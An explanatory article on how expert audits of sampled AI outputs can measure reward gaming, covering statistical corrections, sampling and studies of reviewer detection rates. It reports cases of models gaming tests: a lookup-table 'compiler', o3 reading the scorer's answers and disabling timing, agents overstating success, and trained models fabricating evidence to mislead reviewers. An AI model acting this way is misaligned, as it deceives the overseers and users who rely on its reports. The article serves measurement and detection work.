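# Expert Audits of Sampled AI Outputs as a Check for Reward Gaming

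## What an expert audit of model outputs is, and why reward gaming calls for one

In an expert audit of AI outputs, specialists such as doctors, lawyers, programmers or scientists grade a sample of what a model has already produced. Developers, organisations that use the models and some outside bodies run these audits, mostly because nobody has an answer key for the work in question. The auditors here are concerned with one kind of failure, reward gaming (also called reward hacking), which is behaviour that earns a good score on the measure used to train or grade a model without doing what the measure's designers wanted.

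### How training on a proxy produces gaming

Much of a language model's behaviour comes from a trial-and-error stage of training called reinforcement learning. The model makes many attempts at a task, a program or a person scores them, and the training procedure adjusts the model to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. The score is nearly always a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what the developer wants. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a survey for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, lists the usual proxies: user ratings for helpful conversation, benchmark scores for competence, and passing unit tests (small automatic checks on a program) for working code. The procedure adjusts the model in the same way however an attempt earned its score. If a shortcut scores as well as real work and the model finds it more easily, training makes the shortcut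 more common.

Reward gaming is easiest to see in code, because someone can write a second set of tests. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents, which are language models that write, run and revise programs on their own, 30 large programming tasks, each with some visible tests and some hidden ones. The hidden tests only combined features that the visible tests had checked one at a time. One task was to build a C compiler, a program that translates C code into instructions a machine can run. OpenAI's Codex agent ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler, stored the results in a 2,900-line table, and produced a "compiler" that looked up the answers. It passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones.

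Earlier in the same run, the agent had written a real compiler of 7,900 lines that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. The search procedure favoured whichever version scored best on the visible tests, so it did not select the real compiler. This selection happened during a search rather than training, but selection on a score works the same way in both. Exploits this blatant were rare. More often, an agent built each feature separately and never made them work together. One database built this way passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones, and Zhao and colleagues do not think the agent was gaming the tests on purpose.

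The other standard example is a confident answer that rests on an invented source. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) traces confident falsehoods partly to the scoring of most benchmarks, which give one point for a correct answer and zero for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a one-in-ten chance of being right therefore earns a tenth of a point on average, so a model that always guesses will outscore an otherwise identical model that admits when it doesn't know.

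Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, tested whether invented references fit this pattern. A fake citation looks as well supported as a real one to a rater who does not look it up. Naboulsi put 900 questions on law, science and medicine to twelve versions of openly available models. Some were base models, and others had been through post-training, the later stage in which developers tune a model on instructions and preferences. Asking for citations sharply increased fabrication in the post-trained models but not in the base models, and the two changes differed by 47.8 percentage points. The difference was 41.5 points when the set included three more models, one of them a base model that did fabricate more when asked for citations. Naboulsi also trained a simple scoring model only on the surface features of citations. It rewarded answers for having more citations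 and preferred the post-trained answers 86% of the time.

Naboulsi's verdict on whether this was gaming is "possibly, but not proven". The study predicted that fabrication would rise most where the temptation was greatest, but it did not, and obedience to the request for sources could explain the rest of the findings. The invented source therefore illustrates well what gaming would look like in prose, but it is weaker evidence than the compiler case that gaming occurred.

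### The METR report and what came after

In June 2025, METR, a nonprofit that tests leading AI models, published the best-known documented case of reward gaming. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* describes several tricks by OpenAI's model o3. When asked to write a fast routine for a graphics chip, o3 wrote code that searched the running scoring program for the correct answer it had already computed, and returned that answer. The code also switched off the synchronisation that the scorer needed to measure time, so the routine appeared almost infinitely fast. When METR asked o3 ten times whether this plan fitted the user's intention, it answered no every time.

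How often this happened depended on the task. METR found gaming in 0.7% of o3's runs on HCAST, one of its collections of software tasks, but in every run on one task from RE-Bench, a set of AI research problems. Overall, gaming was more than 43 times as common on RE-Bench, perhaps because the model could read the whole scoring function there. METR thought its counts might be serious underestimates, and a comparison of its two detection methods supports this. On the same runs of another model, METRLOOKED for implausibly high scores and also had a model review the transcripts. Of the five real cases found, both methods caught two, only the transcript review caught another two, and only the high-score method caught the fifth.

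Later studies have found the behaviour to be widespread, though its rate varies widely. Gui (2026), in *Coding or Cheating?*, sealed a test environment so that the answer could not leak, and nearly every model still tried to find it, mostly on the hardest problems. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, told agents that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, and 33% cheated in the first round, before seeing any teammate do so. On *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of tests by the security company Gray Swan, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. The figure for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash was 62.8%, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026). It is unclear whether more capable models cheat more, because the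 studies that Rogero collects have conflicting results.

Those are all tests, whereas most audits have to examine real use. Rogero also cites a review in which the research group Transluce checked real coding sessions for agents overstating their success or weakening the checks on their work. Transluce classed nearly 2% of sessions as severe.

### Why the score cannot show the gaming

A gamed output is, by definition, one that the proxy scored well, so a high score cannot distinguish it from good work. In experiments by Zhao and colleagues, all the models did almost equally well on the visible tests, and only the hidden tests showed a clear difference between them. Sometimes a score is so high that it reveals the gaming, which is how METR caught many of the RE-Bench cases. This doesn't work when scores are capped, as in HCAST, where a successful cheat and an honest solution both get the maximum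 score of 1.

How evaluators score cheating can greatly change a model's measured ability. METR (2026) tried to estimate the "time horizon" of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, meaning the length of software task, in human working time, at which the model succeeds half the time. The estimate was about 11 hours when METR counted cheating attempts as failures and more than 270 hours when it counted them as successes.

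Improving the proxy helps somewhat. When Zhao and colleagues added tests of combined features to the visible set, the gap between visible and hidden scores fell from 35 points to 9 on the database task, but grew by 25 points on the compiler task. METR warned in 2025 that using a model to detect and penalise cheating during training makes that monitor one more proxy, and rewards whatever cheating it misses. A fall in visible cheating is then hard to interpret. METR made the same point about GPT-5.6 Sol, saying that if later models misbehave much less openly, they may have learned to evade detection.

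In a laboratory, researchers can detect reward gaming by setting up tasks whose correct answers or loopholes they already know. Zhao and colleagues had hidden tests and a reference program that passed them. Efroni (2026) planted loopholes in the tasks of *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* so that any use of one is detected automatically. Deployed outputs come with neither reference answers nor planted loopholes. People ask a model for a diagnosis or a contract summary because they do not already have one, so there is nothing to compare the output with. Naboulsi adds that nobody can plant an opportunity to invent a citation, since the opportunity exists whenever a model has to support a claim, and that checking means searching the published literature. Someone who knows the subject therefore has to read the work. METR needed such readers even for automatically scored code, because telling a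 clever optimisation from a brittle trick often took specific knowledge and careful reading.

### An expensive truth, consulted now and then

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) already discussed pairing a quick measure with an occasional slow one. It used the example of an office-cleaning robot. If the robot earns reward for seeing no mess, it might close its eyes. A better measure of what its owner wants is how happy the user would be after inspecting the result for a few hours. Nobody can spend those hours on every training example, so designers rely on signals that are quick to check, such as visible dirt on the floor.

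They proposed combining limited use of the true objective with frequent use of the proxy, and learning when the proxy is reliable. They considered revealing the true reward on a random subset of attempts, and letting the learner request it where it would be most informative. Under either scheme, sweeping dirt under the rug should no longer benefit the learner, because it breaks the link between the proxy and the true reward.

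An expert audit uses this structure for measurement, whereas Amodei and colleagues meant it for training. They could treat the detailed inspection as the truth because they had defined the problem that way. In practice, an expert with twenty minutes and a case file is a better proxy than a unit test or a thumbs-up, but is still a proxy and can also be fooled.

### The steps of an audit

Doctors at an imaginary hospital use a model to draft discharge summaries, the notes that go home with a patient. The model wrote 20,000 last quarter, and the hospital wants to know how many were bad.

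The auditors first write down which outputs the audit covers, for example all 20,000, including drafts that doctors threw away. This guards against someone later choosing which outputs to count in order to get a convenient rate. METR's two figures for o3, 0.7% and 100% of runs, describe the same model on different sets of tasks, and someone who chose the set afterwards could have reported either.

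Next, the auditors draw the sample. In a random sample, each output has a known chance of selection, which protects against picking the interesting cases and lets the auditors estimate a rate for the whole set. A targeted sample consists of outputs already flagged as suspect by a source such as an AI grader, a language model instructed to judge another model's outputs. Targeting saves expert time when bad outputs are rare. At o3's HCAST rate of 0.7%, a random sample of 100 runs has about an even chance of containing no gaming. However, auditors can infer little about the share of bad outputs in the whole set from the share in a targeted sample, and experts never see the cases that the grader misses.

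Auditors can review both the outputs a classifier finds most suspicious and a random sample of the rest. In a pilot for its 2025 report, METR built a classifier to look for gaming in o3's written reasoning, and OpenAI ran it on 2,752 of METR's past queries. OpenAI then sent back the 15 highest-scoring cases and 10 drawn at random from the rest. METR could use the 15 to check whether the classifier had found real gaming. Only the 10 random cases, a very small sample, could reveal gaming it had missed among the other 2,737.

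Before the review starts, someone else removes the model's name, any indication of whether a person or a machine wrote the text, and any earlier verdict, because these might sway the reviewers. A doctor who knows that software has flagged a summary will look for the fault, but may skim a summary that passed. The hospital can also include a control sample of work known to be good, without telling the reviewers, to find out how harsh they are.

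The reviewers then grade against written criteria, so that they judge every summary by the same standard. Some cases are hard to classify. On one programming task, o3 often tried to read an answer file that did not exist. METR counted this as gaming because it looked like a habit from training, but conceded that trying to read absent answers might not be cheating. Setting a rule beforehand keeps such decisions from drifting toward the result somebody wants. A summary that gives the wrong dose may be an honest mistake by a model that could not do better. Reviewers who see only the output often cannot tell such a mistake from gaming, so they count bad outputs instead.

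At least two reviewers should grade each item separately, with a third person or a discussion to settle disagreements. This reduces the effect of one reviewer's mistakes or personal standards. The initial grades also show how much the experts agree, often reported as kappa, a statistic that corrects for the agreement expected by chance. In the citation study, Naboulsi had only one annotator check the AI grader, so the study has no measure of agreement between experts, which Naboulsi lists as a limitation.

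Finally, the auditors report a rate, along with the sample size, how they drew the sample, and whether errors probably make the rate too high or too low. Naboulsi describes a good example by Ren and colleagues, who studied shortcuts on science benchmarks and had blinded PhD annotators label 300 solutions using written guidelines. The researchers' automatic detector missed 39% of the cases the experts confirmed, so they present all their published rates as lower bounds.

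### When the reviewers are wrong

Experts also miss things, and three rates describe how. Suppose one reviewer at the hospital grades 200 summaries, of which 20 are truly bad.

| | Reviewer flags it | Reviewer passes it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truly bad | 14 | 6 | 20 |
| Truly good | 9 | 171 | 180 |
| Total | 23 | 177 | 200 |

The detection rate is the share of truly bad outputs that the reviewer flags, here 14 of 20, or 70%. The false approval rate is the share of truly bad outputs that the reviewer passes, here 6 of 20, or 30%, and it always equals one minus the detection rate. The false alarm rate is instead the share of good outputs that the reviewer flags, here 9 of 180, or 5%.

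The hospital sees only the bottom row. Its apparent rate, the share of audited outputs that the reviewer flagged, is 23 of 200, or 11.5%. This is close to the true 10% because nine false alarms roughly offset six misses. With a different reviewer, the apparent rate might be further off, and correcting it requires knowing the reviewer's error rates. To fill in the top row, somebody has to give the reviewer planted errors, which are mistakes made on purpose, and count how many get flagged. The control sample is used in the same way to fill in the row of good outputs.

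## What the number of flagged outputs says about the true rate

The hospital's reviewer flagged 11.5% of the summaries when 10% were bad, because there were slightly more false alarms than misses. If the auditors know how often the reviewer makes each kind of mistake, they can work out the true share of bad summaries from the share flagged.

### From flags to a rate

Call the true share of bad outputs p. Reviewers flag some of the bad outputs, at the detection rate, and some of the good ones, at the false alarm rate, so

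apparent rate = p × detection rate + (1 − p) × false alarm rate.

For the hospital this is 0.10 × 0.70 + 0.90 × 0.05 = 0.115. Auditors normally know the apparent rate and want p, so they rearrange:

p = (apparent rate − false alarm rate) ÷ (detection rate − false alarm rate).

For the hospital, the formula gives (0.115 − 0.05) ÷ (0.70 − 0.05) = 0.10, which is the true rate. The reviewer would flag 5% of the summaries even if all of them were good. Replacing a good summary with a bad one raises the chance of a flag by 65 percentage points, so the formula subtracts 5 points from the flag rate and divides the result by 65 points.

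Epidemiologists call this the Rogan–Gladen correction. *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (Rogan and Gladen, 1978) showed that the share of positive tests is "a bad estimate" of how common a disease is. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applied the correction to AI graders. In one example, a grader catches 70% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of right ones. Its two kinds of mistake cancel out when exactly 25% of answers are wrong. The flagged share is too high below that point and too low above it, so raw flags make models look more alike than they are. With this grader, a model that is wrong 5% of the time gets flagged 13% of the time, and one that is wrong 45% of the time gets flagged 37%.

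When bad outputs are rare, most of the error in the estimated rate comes from false alarms. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pinterest estimates the share of views that go to forbidden content. If the true share is 0.1%, a false alarm rate of 0.1% means that about half of all flags are wrong. The paper's rule of thumb is to correct the estimate once the false alarm rate reaches about a tenth of the measured rate.

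### When the correction breaks down

The formula fails if reviewers flag good and bad outputs equally often, because the denominator is then zero and the apparent rate is the same whatever p is. If the two rates are close, the formula divides by a small number, which magnifies any error in the inputs.

The detection and false alarm rates used in the correction are also estimates. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a survey in East Africa in which 12 of 225 pregnant participants, or 5.3%, tested positive for HIV on a rapid test. An earlier study had put the test's detection rate at 94.1% and its false alarm rate at 3.1%. Correcting for these cut the estimate to 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points, so the data are compatible with anything from zero to nearly 10%. Most of that uncertainty comes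 from the false alarm rate, which was based on only 32 people without HIV, one of whom tested positive. In an audit of AI outputs, reviewing more outputs would not reduce that uncertainty. Lee and colleagues calculate that for one fairly good grader, even with an unlimited number of graded answers, about 200 examples with known labels are needed to get the confidence interval under 10 percentage points wide.

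Sometimes the formula gives an impossible answer. If the hospital's reviewer had flagged only 3% of summaries, it would put the share of bad ones at minus 3%. That can be bad luck in a small sample, but it can also mean that the assumed error rates are wrong for this material. Edwards and colleagues stress that the correction is valid only if error rates measured in one setting also hold where the auditors use them. This is the hardest condition to meet for reward gaming, and the formula can give a plausible answer even when the condition fails.

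### Gaming doubles and the flags stay level

In an invented example, auditors review 1,000 outputs from a model, 5% of which are gamed. They catch 44% of the gamed outputs and wrongly flag 10% of the good ones. The developer then trains the model further, and the auditors review another 1,000 outputs. Now 10% are gamed, but the auditors catch only 26% of them.

| | Before further training | After |
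|---|---|---|
| Gamed outputs | 50 | 100 |
| Gamed outputs that reviewers flag | 22 | 26 |
| Good outputs that reviewers flag | 95 | 90 |
| All flags | 117 | 116 |
| Gamed outputs that reviewers pass | 28 | 74 |

Gaming has doubled from 5% to 10%, but the auditors would report no change. Applying the correction with the old detection rate gives (0.116 − 0.10) ÷ (0.44 − 0.10), or 4.7%, slightly down from 5.0%. Only the new detection rate gives the true 10%. Double-checking the flags would not reveal the increase either. The share of flags that were correct rose from 19% in the first audit to 22% in the second, so the reviewers would seem to have improved slightly.

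This happens because the number of flags beyond the false alarm rate depends on p multiplied by the difference between the detection and false alarm rates. That difference fell from 34 points to 16 while p doubled, so the product barely changed. These numbers were chosen to cancel almost exactly, which would be a coincidence in practice, but any fall in detection hides part of a rise in gaming.

Such a fall is likely when training rewards approval. A bad output gets a low reward if a rater catches it and a high one if the rater misses it, so the model learns to produce more of the errors that people tend to miss. Reviewers may then catch a smaller share of errors even if they are as careful as before. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) reports a drop on programming tasks of about the 18 points used in the example. Planted errors usually haven't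 been selected for being hard to notice. If a colleague puts a wrong dose into a discharge summary as a test, the share of reviewers who notice it is a fair estimate of how often they catch ordinary mistakes, but it probably overestimates how often they catch gamed work.

Lee and colleagues showed that the correction remains valid when the share of good outputs changes, provided that the grader's error rates depend only on whether an output is right or wrong. Gaming violates that condition, because how an output is wrong affects whether anyone notices.

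Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, tested what happens when evaluators measure a grader's error rates on one model and reuse them on another. The graders were AI models, and the questions came from MMLU-Pro, a benchmark with known answers. In biology, Google's Gemma 3 was 4.8 points more accurate than Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, but one grader's raw scores put Gemma 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models' scores with the same error rates widened that gap to 33 points, with a confidence interval well below zero. The grader was much worse at telling Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones. The difference between its detection and false alarm rates was 9 points for Gemma and 38 for Qwen. Measuring the error rates separately for each model gave an interval from 64 points behind to 53 ahead, too wide to show which model was more accurate.

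Auditors therefore need to measure the detection rate again whenever the model changes, using the new model's outputs. One way is to have a slower, more thorough panel re-examine a random share of the outputs the reviewers graded, including those they passed. Dobi and colleagues do something similar at Pinterest, where people check a random part of each day's AI-labelled sample, because a validation set chosen for convenience can misstate the error rates. The panel can also be fooled. If auditors can't remeasure the detection rate, they can at least publish a range for the true rate. With 116 flags and a 10% false-alarm rate, the estimated share of gamed outputs is 4.7% if reviewers catch 44% of them and 32% if they catch 15%.

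### Combining a random sample with a targeted one

Auditors can still estimate the overall rate from a partly targeted sample if they weight each reviewed output by one divided by its chance of selection. An output with a one-in-five chance of selection counts as five outputs.

Suppose an AI grader marks 1,000 of the hospital's 20,000 summaries as suspect. Doctors review a random 200 of those and a random 200 of the other 19,000. Assume for now that the doctors make no mistakes.

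| | Summaries | Reviewed | Found bad | Each stands for | Estimated bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suspect | 1,000 | 200 | 60 | 5 | 300 |
| The rest | 19,000 | 200 | 4 | 95 | 380 |

The estimate is 680 bad summaries, or 3.4%. Pooling the 400 reviews would give 16%, and the suspect group alone would give 30%, but neither figure is the rate for all the hospital's summaries. The suspect group establishes only that at least about 300 of the 20,000 are bad, or 1.5%. The doctors' reviews of that group don't show how many of the other 19,000 are bad. In this example, the AI grader had passed more than half of the bad summaries.

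The estimated total of 680 is uncertain because 380 of it comes from only four reviewed cases. If the doctors had happened to draw two such cases instead, the total would have been 490. In METR's pilot on o3, each of the 10 randomly drawn queries stood for about 274 others, so a single case of gaming among them would have changed the estimate substantially.

Pinterest's system gives each item its own chance of selection instead of sorting items into two groups. That chance rises with the number of views the item got and with a risk score from the company's safety models. Dividing each sampled item's contribution by its chance of selection then corrects the estimate for the uneven sampling. Over a year of daily use, adding the risk score raised the share of violations in the sample by a factor of 6 to 11, depending on the policy. When Dobi and colleagues degraded the score in a simulation,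 the estimate stayed within 0.3% of the truth on average, though its confidence interval widened by up to 63%. Relying too heavily on the score also widens the interval, because a few items that were unlikely to be selected then get very large weights. In their simulation, the setting that relied most on the score made the interval almost three times as wide as the moderate setting did.

Weighting can't correct for outputs that had no chance of selection. If experts see only what an AI grader flags, their sample can't represent the outputs it didn't flag, however it is weighted. This is why Pinterest gives even the lowest-scoring items a small chance of being selected.

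Weighting also magnifies reviewers' mistakes. If the hospital's doctors wrongly flag 1% of good summaries, about two of the four "bad" cases among the rest will be false alarms, and each counts 95 times. It is safest to apply the Rogan–Gladen correction to each group separately, using error rates measured in that group. The share of bad summaries that doctors catch may well differ between the groups, since a bad summary that got past the AI grader may also be harder for a doctor to spot.

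### Estimating what two reviewers both missed

Two reviewers who grade the same outputs separately can roughly estimate their detection rates without planted errors. Say reviewer A finds 30 bad outputs and reviewer B finds 25, with 15 in common. B found 15 of A's 30, so B seems to catch about half of the bad outputs. If B's 25 are half of the total, the total is 50. Together the reviewers found 40, which leaves about 10 that both missed.

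The general formula multiplies A's count by B's count and divides by the overlap. George Pólya proposed it for misprints in 1976, although according to Cut the Knot's *Proofreading Example*, Chandra Sekar and Edward Deming had published the same estimate in 1949. Biologists use it to estimate animal populations by marking one catch and counting the marked animals in the next. If there is no overlap, the formula divides by zero. Chapman's variant avoids this by adding one to each of the three counts and subtracting one from the result, which gives about 49 here.

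Klazar (2025) proved in *Cardinalities in proofreading* that the estimate is usually close when there are many errors and the two readers work independently, each with a fixed chance of catching any given error. But some real errors are harder to catch than others. Suppose that 80 outputs are bad, and that 30 of these are gamed so well that neither reviewer could spot them. If A catches 60% of the other 50 and B catches half, the counts are the same as before: 30, 25 and 15. The formula still gives 50 because the 30 well-disguised outputs don't affect the counts.

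A less extreme mix of easy and hard errors also makes the estimate too low. El-Emam and Laitenberger (1999), in *Evaluating Capture-Recapture Models with Two Inspectors*, simulated pairs of inspectors looking for 30 defects in a software document. When each inspector had a 72% chance of finding any defect, the typical estimate was 3% too low. When 20 of the 30 were hard to find, with an 8% chance each, it was 57% too low, or about 13 defects instead of 30. Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam, in *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections*, also report that capture-recapture underestimates the number of remaining faults, because software work does not fully meet the method's assumptions. According to *Quantitative evaluation of capture-recapture models to control software inspections*, no version of the method is accurate enough with fewer than four inspectors.

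A third reviewer helps somewhat, because two reviewers' lists aren't enough to tell whether the reviewers tend to catch the same things. *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases*, a review of similar estimates for disease cases, recommends at least three sources for that reason. But a third reviewer with the same training as the first two may miss the same problems, and a model trained on approval will tend to produce outputs with those problems.

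False alarms instead raise the estimate, because two reviewers seldom wrongly flag the same output. If A and B each wrongly flag five more outputs, with no overlap between the two sets, the formula gives 35 × 30 ÷ 15 = 70. Takamatsu, Murakami and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization*, where they could compare their estimate with a complete record of the references between files in a computer-checked proof. A text search in which 18% of the matches were false inflated the estimate by 22%.

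Auditors should therefore confirm the flags before using the formula, and then treat the result as a probable minimum. Close agreement between the reviewers doesn't show that they found every case. If both flag the same 30 outputs and nothing else, the formula gives a total of 30, even if both missed another 50.

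## Experiments with known errors: what expert reviewers catch and miss

Most experiments on how often reviewers catch bad work use planted errors. To test reviewers on a model that has learned in training to win their approval, researchers have to train such a model on a task with an answer key, hide the key from the reviewers, and count how many wrong answers they accept.

### Planted errors

In *EduPanel*, Dong, Lin and Lee (2026) planted errors in an AI grader's scores for teaching videos. Their 12 reviewers came from universities in Taiwan and all had teaching experience. Each watched 12 videos on physics, biology, mathematics and computer science, and scored every video from 1 to 5 on ten qualities, such as factual accuracy, use of examples and pacing. In a second round, the reviewers saw the AI grader's score and reasons for each quality, rated their agreement from 1 to 5, and could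 change their own score. Dong and colleagues had moved some of the AI scores by at least two points. They warned the reviewers that the AI grader could be wrong, but did not say that any scores had been altered.

If an agreement mark of 1 or 2 counts as a catch, the reviewers caught the planted errors 44% of the time. They gave equally low marks to 10% of the AI scores that were about right. The catch rate rose with the size of the error, from 29% for two points to 41% for three and 55% for four. A four-point error, a 1 turned into a 5 or the reverse, is the largest possible on this scale, and the reviewers still missed it nearly half the time.

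The 44% depends on the cutoff, since a reviewer who marked 3 may have had doubts. Reviewers do somewhat better on a measure that needs no cutoff. Given one planted error and one correct score chosen at random, there is a 77% chance that the planted error got the lower agreement mark, compared with 50% for guessing. Reviewers often seem to have doubted a false score without being ready to reject it.

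They also had advantages that auditors usually lack. They had already scored each video themselves, so they could compare the AI grader's judgment with their own, and Dong and colleagues had excluded any planted error that required outside knowledge to spot. On the other hand, teaching quality is partly a matter of taste, so a generous mark for pacing is easier to accept than a wrong dose in a discharge summary.

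The reviewers rarely changed their own scores. They revised 21% of them where the AI score was a planted error and 17% where it was about right. Keeping one's own score is a good response to a false AI score, and only about 11 of 312 ratings moved toward the planted score and away from the truth. But the final scores therefore show almost nothing about which AI scores the reviewers distrusted, so auditors who want to know what their experts noticed have to ask them directly.

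An error that nobody planted is more worrying. In a video on meiosis, the cell division that produces eggs and sperm, the narrator says DNA is copied during a stage called prophase I, but it is actually copied before the division starts. All 12 reviewers accepted the explanation as essentially correct on their first viewing, and one remarked that they didn't know enough to judge it. The reviewers were experienced teachers, but apparently not cell biologists. People described as experts in a study can lack the subject knowledge an auditor needs.

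Biro and colleagues (2025) tested how well doctors check AI-drafted replies to patients, a task some doctors now do every day. According to PcMED Project's summary of the study, *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, 20 primary-care doctors in the Baltimore and Washington area reviewed and edited drafted replies to 18 patient messages before "sending" them. Four drafts contained an error. On average the doctors missed two-thirds of the faulty drafts, and only one doctor fixed all four.

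Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* lists the four errors. Three were a typo in the name of a medicine, out-of-date advice on COVID-19 vaccination, and a failure to recognise urgent signs of a possible blood clot. In the fourth, a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, was treated as a stomach bug, and only five of the 20 doctors caught it. At least 13 doctors missed each error, and between 35% and 45% sent each faulty draft unedited. Afterwards, 90% said they trusted the AI's performance and 75% thought the drafts were safe to use.

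Biro and colleagues suspect that readers pay less attention after a run of good drafts, and that the problem grows as the software gets more reliable. If they are right, experiments like these overstate how well reviewers catch rare errors. Four of the 18 drafts (22%) were bad, whereas an auditor would read about a hundred outputs for each gamed one if 1% were gamed. However, the doctors' job was to send replies, and someone whose only job is to find faults might well do better. With 20 doctors and four errors, the study is also too small to rank kinds of error by how often reviewers miss them.

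People also miss many errors in one another's work, so AI isn't the whole explanation. *What errors do peer reviewers detect* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2008) used a trial with 607 reviewers for the *BMJ*, a medical journal, to see which major and minor errors reviewers find and whether training helps. The reviewers missed most of the major errors. They weren't rushing, since *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review*, a systematic review of such trials, reports that the *BMJ* reviewers who had training spent an average of 117 minutes per paper and the others about 109. In the four training trials that the review pooled, training did not improve the quality of the reports, although the results varied a lot.

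Security reviews of code give similar results. When researchers hired 30 developers to examine a small web application with seven known vulnerabilities, none found all seven, and more experienced developers were not necessarily more accurate. Developers who reported more real vulnerabilities also tended to report more false ones, so some apparent skill at detection may be a greater willingness to flag things. In later experiments, a fair number of developers who had missed a vulnerability found it once they were told it was there, which suggests they had not been looking for it the first time. Many others still could not find it, particularly when the code gave no hint of how an attack would work.

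### Wrong answers that training has made persuasive

Wen and colleagues ran the best-known experiment on errors that training may have made harder for reviewers to catch. They studied reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers collect people's ratings of outputs, train a reward model to predict those ratings, and then train the main model to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly.

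In the first task, which tested reading comprehension, the model got a question about a long passage, chose one of two possible answers, and argued for its choice. Wen's team hired 35 reviewers through Upwork, a freelancing website. All were native English speakers, and most described themselves as teachers, writers, editors or college students. They could see the passage and had three minutes to decide which answer was right. The answer key came from groups of three to five people who had no time limit.

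The second task used contest-style programming problems. Ten computer science or electronic engineering students, all experienced in Python, had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct. They could write their own tests and run the program. The answer key was a set of tests for each problem, 34 on average, and a program had to pass all of them to count as correct.

For each task, the reviewers judged answers the model gave to 250 questions before and after training. They did not know which version had written an answer, never saw the same question twice, and earned more for a correct verdict.

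Wen and colleagues used two reward models for the reading task. One was trained on people's judgments of similar arguments, and the other on a large public collection of users' preferences between chatbots. They had too few human ratings of code to train a third, so they ran a pilot to see how their reviewers worked, and found that the reviewers wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program. The training therefore rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests in the key.

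| Task and source of the reward | Rise in approval after training | False approval rate before | False approval rate after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgments of similar arguments | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, chatbot preferences | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The models were hardly more accurate after training, but the reviewers approved their work more often. The false approval rate rose by as much as 24.1 percentage points on reading and by 18.3 on programming. These rates cover only the questions that both versions of the model got wrong, so a change in difficulty doesn't distort the comparison. The worst result came from the first reading set-up, where the reviewers' verdicts on the trained model were wrong 58.5% of the time, more often than if they had guessed at random.

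The reviewers made more errors after the model was trained, even though they put in at least as much effort. On the reading task they used the full three minutes with both versions of the model. On programming they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more varied tests. Between 71% and 90% of the reviewers, depending on the set-up, made more errors after the training than before, so the result did not come from a few gullible people.

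On the reading task, the model made up evidence both before and after training. Before training, the made-up evidence was sometimes nonsensical or irrelevant, and the model might start an argument by defending one answer and end it by defending the other. After training, its arguments were consistent and their fallacies were harder to spot. In one case the trained model supported a wrong answer about open-access publishing with made-up economic statistics, and the reviewer cited those statistics as a reason to agree. It also quoted real sentences from the passage that seemed to favour the wrong answer, which could mislead even a reviewer who checked the quotations.

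On the programming task, reviewers often began by scanning for common mistakes, such as reading past the end of a list, but the trained model made fewer of these. It also wrote programs with fewer separate helper functions and more tangled logic, so the reviewers stopped trying to follow the code and relied on tests instead. The trained model's wrong programs could pass all three to five tests that a reviewer wrote, whereas the original model's wrong programs typically failed the first. Wen and colleagues show two wrong solutions to the same problem. The original model's program passed 58.3% of the tests in the key, and its mistake was easy to see in a short function called "check". The trained model's program passed only 26.8% of the tests in the key, but it passed every test the reviewer tried.

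They also tried an automatic detector that reads a model's internal activity. It separated bad programs from good ones almost perfectly on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code, but did little better than guessing on the programs from this experiment. Although the detector is software rather than a human reviewer, its result is another reason to doubt that success with deliberate flaws carries over to flaws that training produces unintentionally.

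### The dispute over the reading results

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, argue that much of this may come from bugs. While rerunning the reading experiment to build on it, they noticed that their trained models gave the same letter as the answer about 98% of the time. They then found that the original code cut each passage off after a few hundred words, and they estimate that 86% to 88% of the shortened passages no longer contained enough to answer the question. The main model therefore usually could not work out the right answer, and the reward model, which never received the passage, could not have recognised it. This left the main model with little to learn except how to sound convincing.

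Chandna and colleagues then reran the set-up that used chatbot preferences, giving both models the full passage. They replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1 because Llama 2 could not take in texts of that length. They also rewrote the prompts and had the model reason before answering. In the original experiment, accuracy had stayed at around 50%. It now rose from 49% to 72% during training, and the gaming disappeared.

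Chandna's team changed several things at once in their corrected run. In a further test, they kept the new model and prompts but shortened the passages again. Accuracy fell back to roughly chance, as expected, but the pattern they call gaming, in which the reward rises while accuracy falls, did not return. The shortened passages explain why the original model never learned to answer correctly. Either the newer model or the better prompts were enough to stop the gaming, but the team did not have the computing budget to find out which. If such modest changes remove the effect, it may be fragile, which is a separate problem for the original claim.

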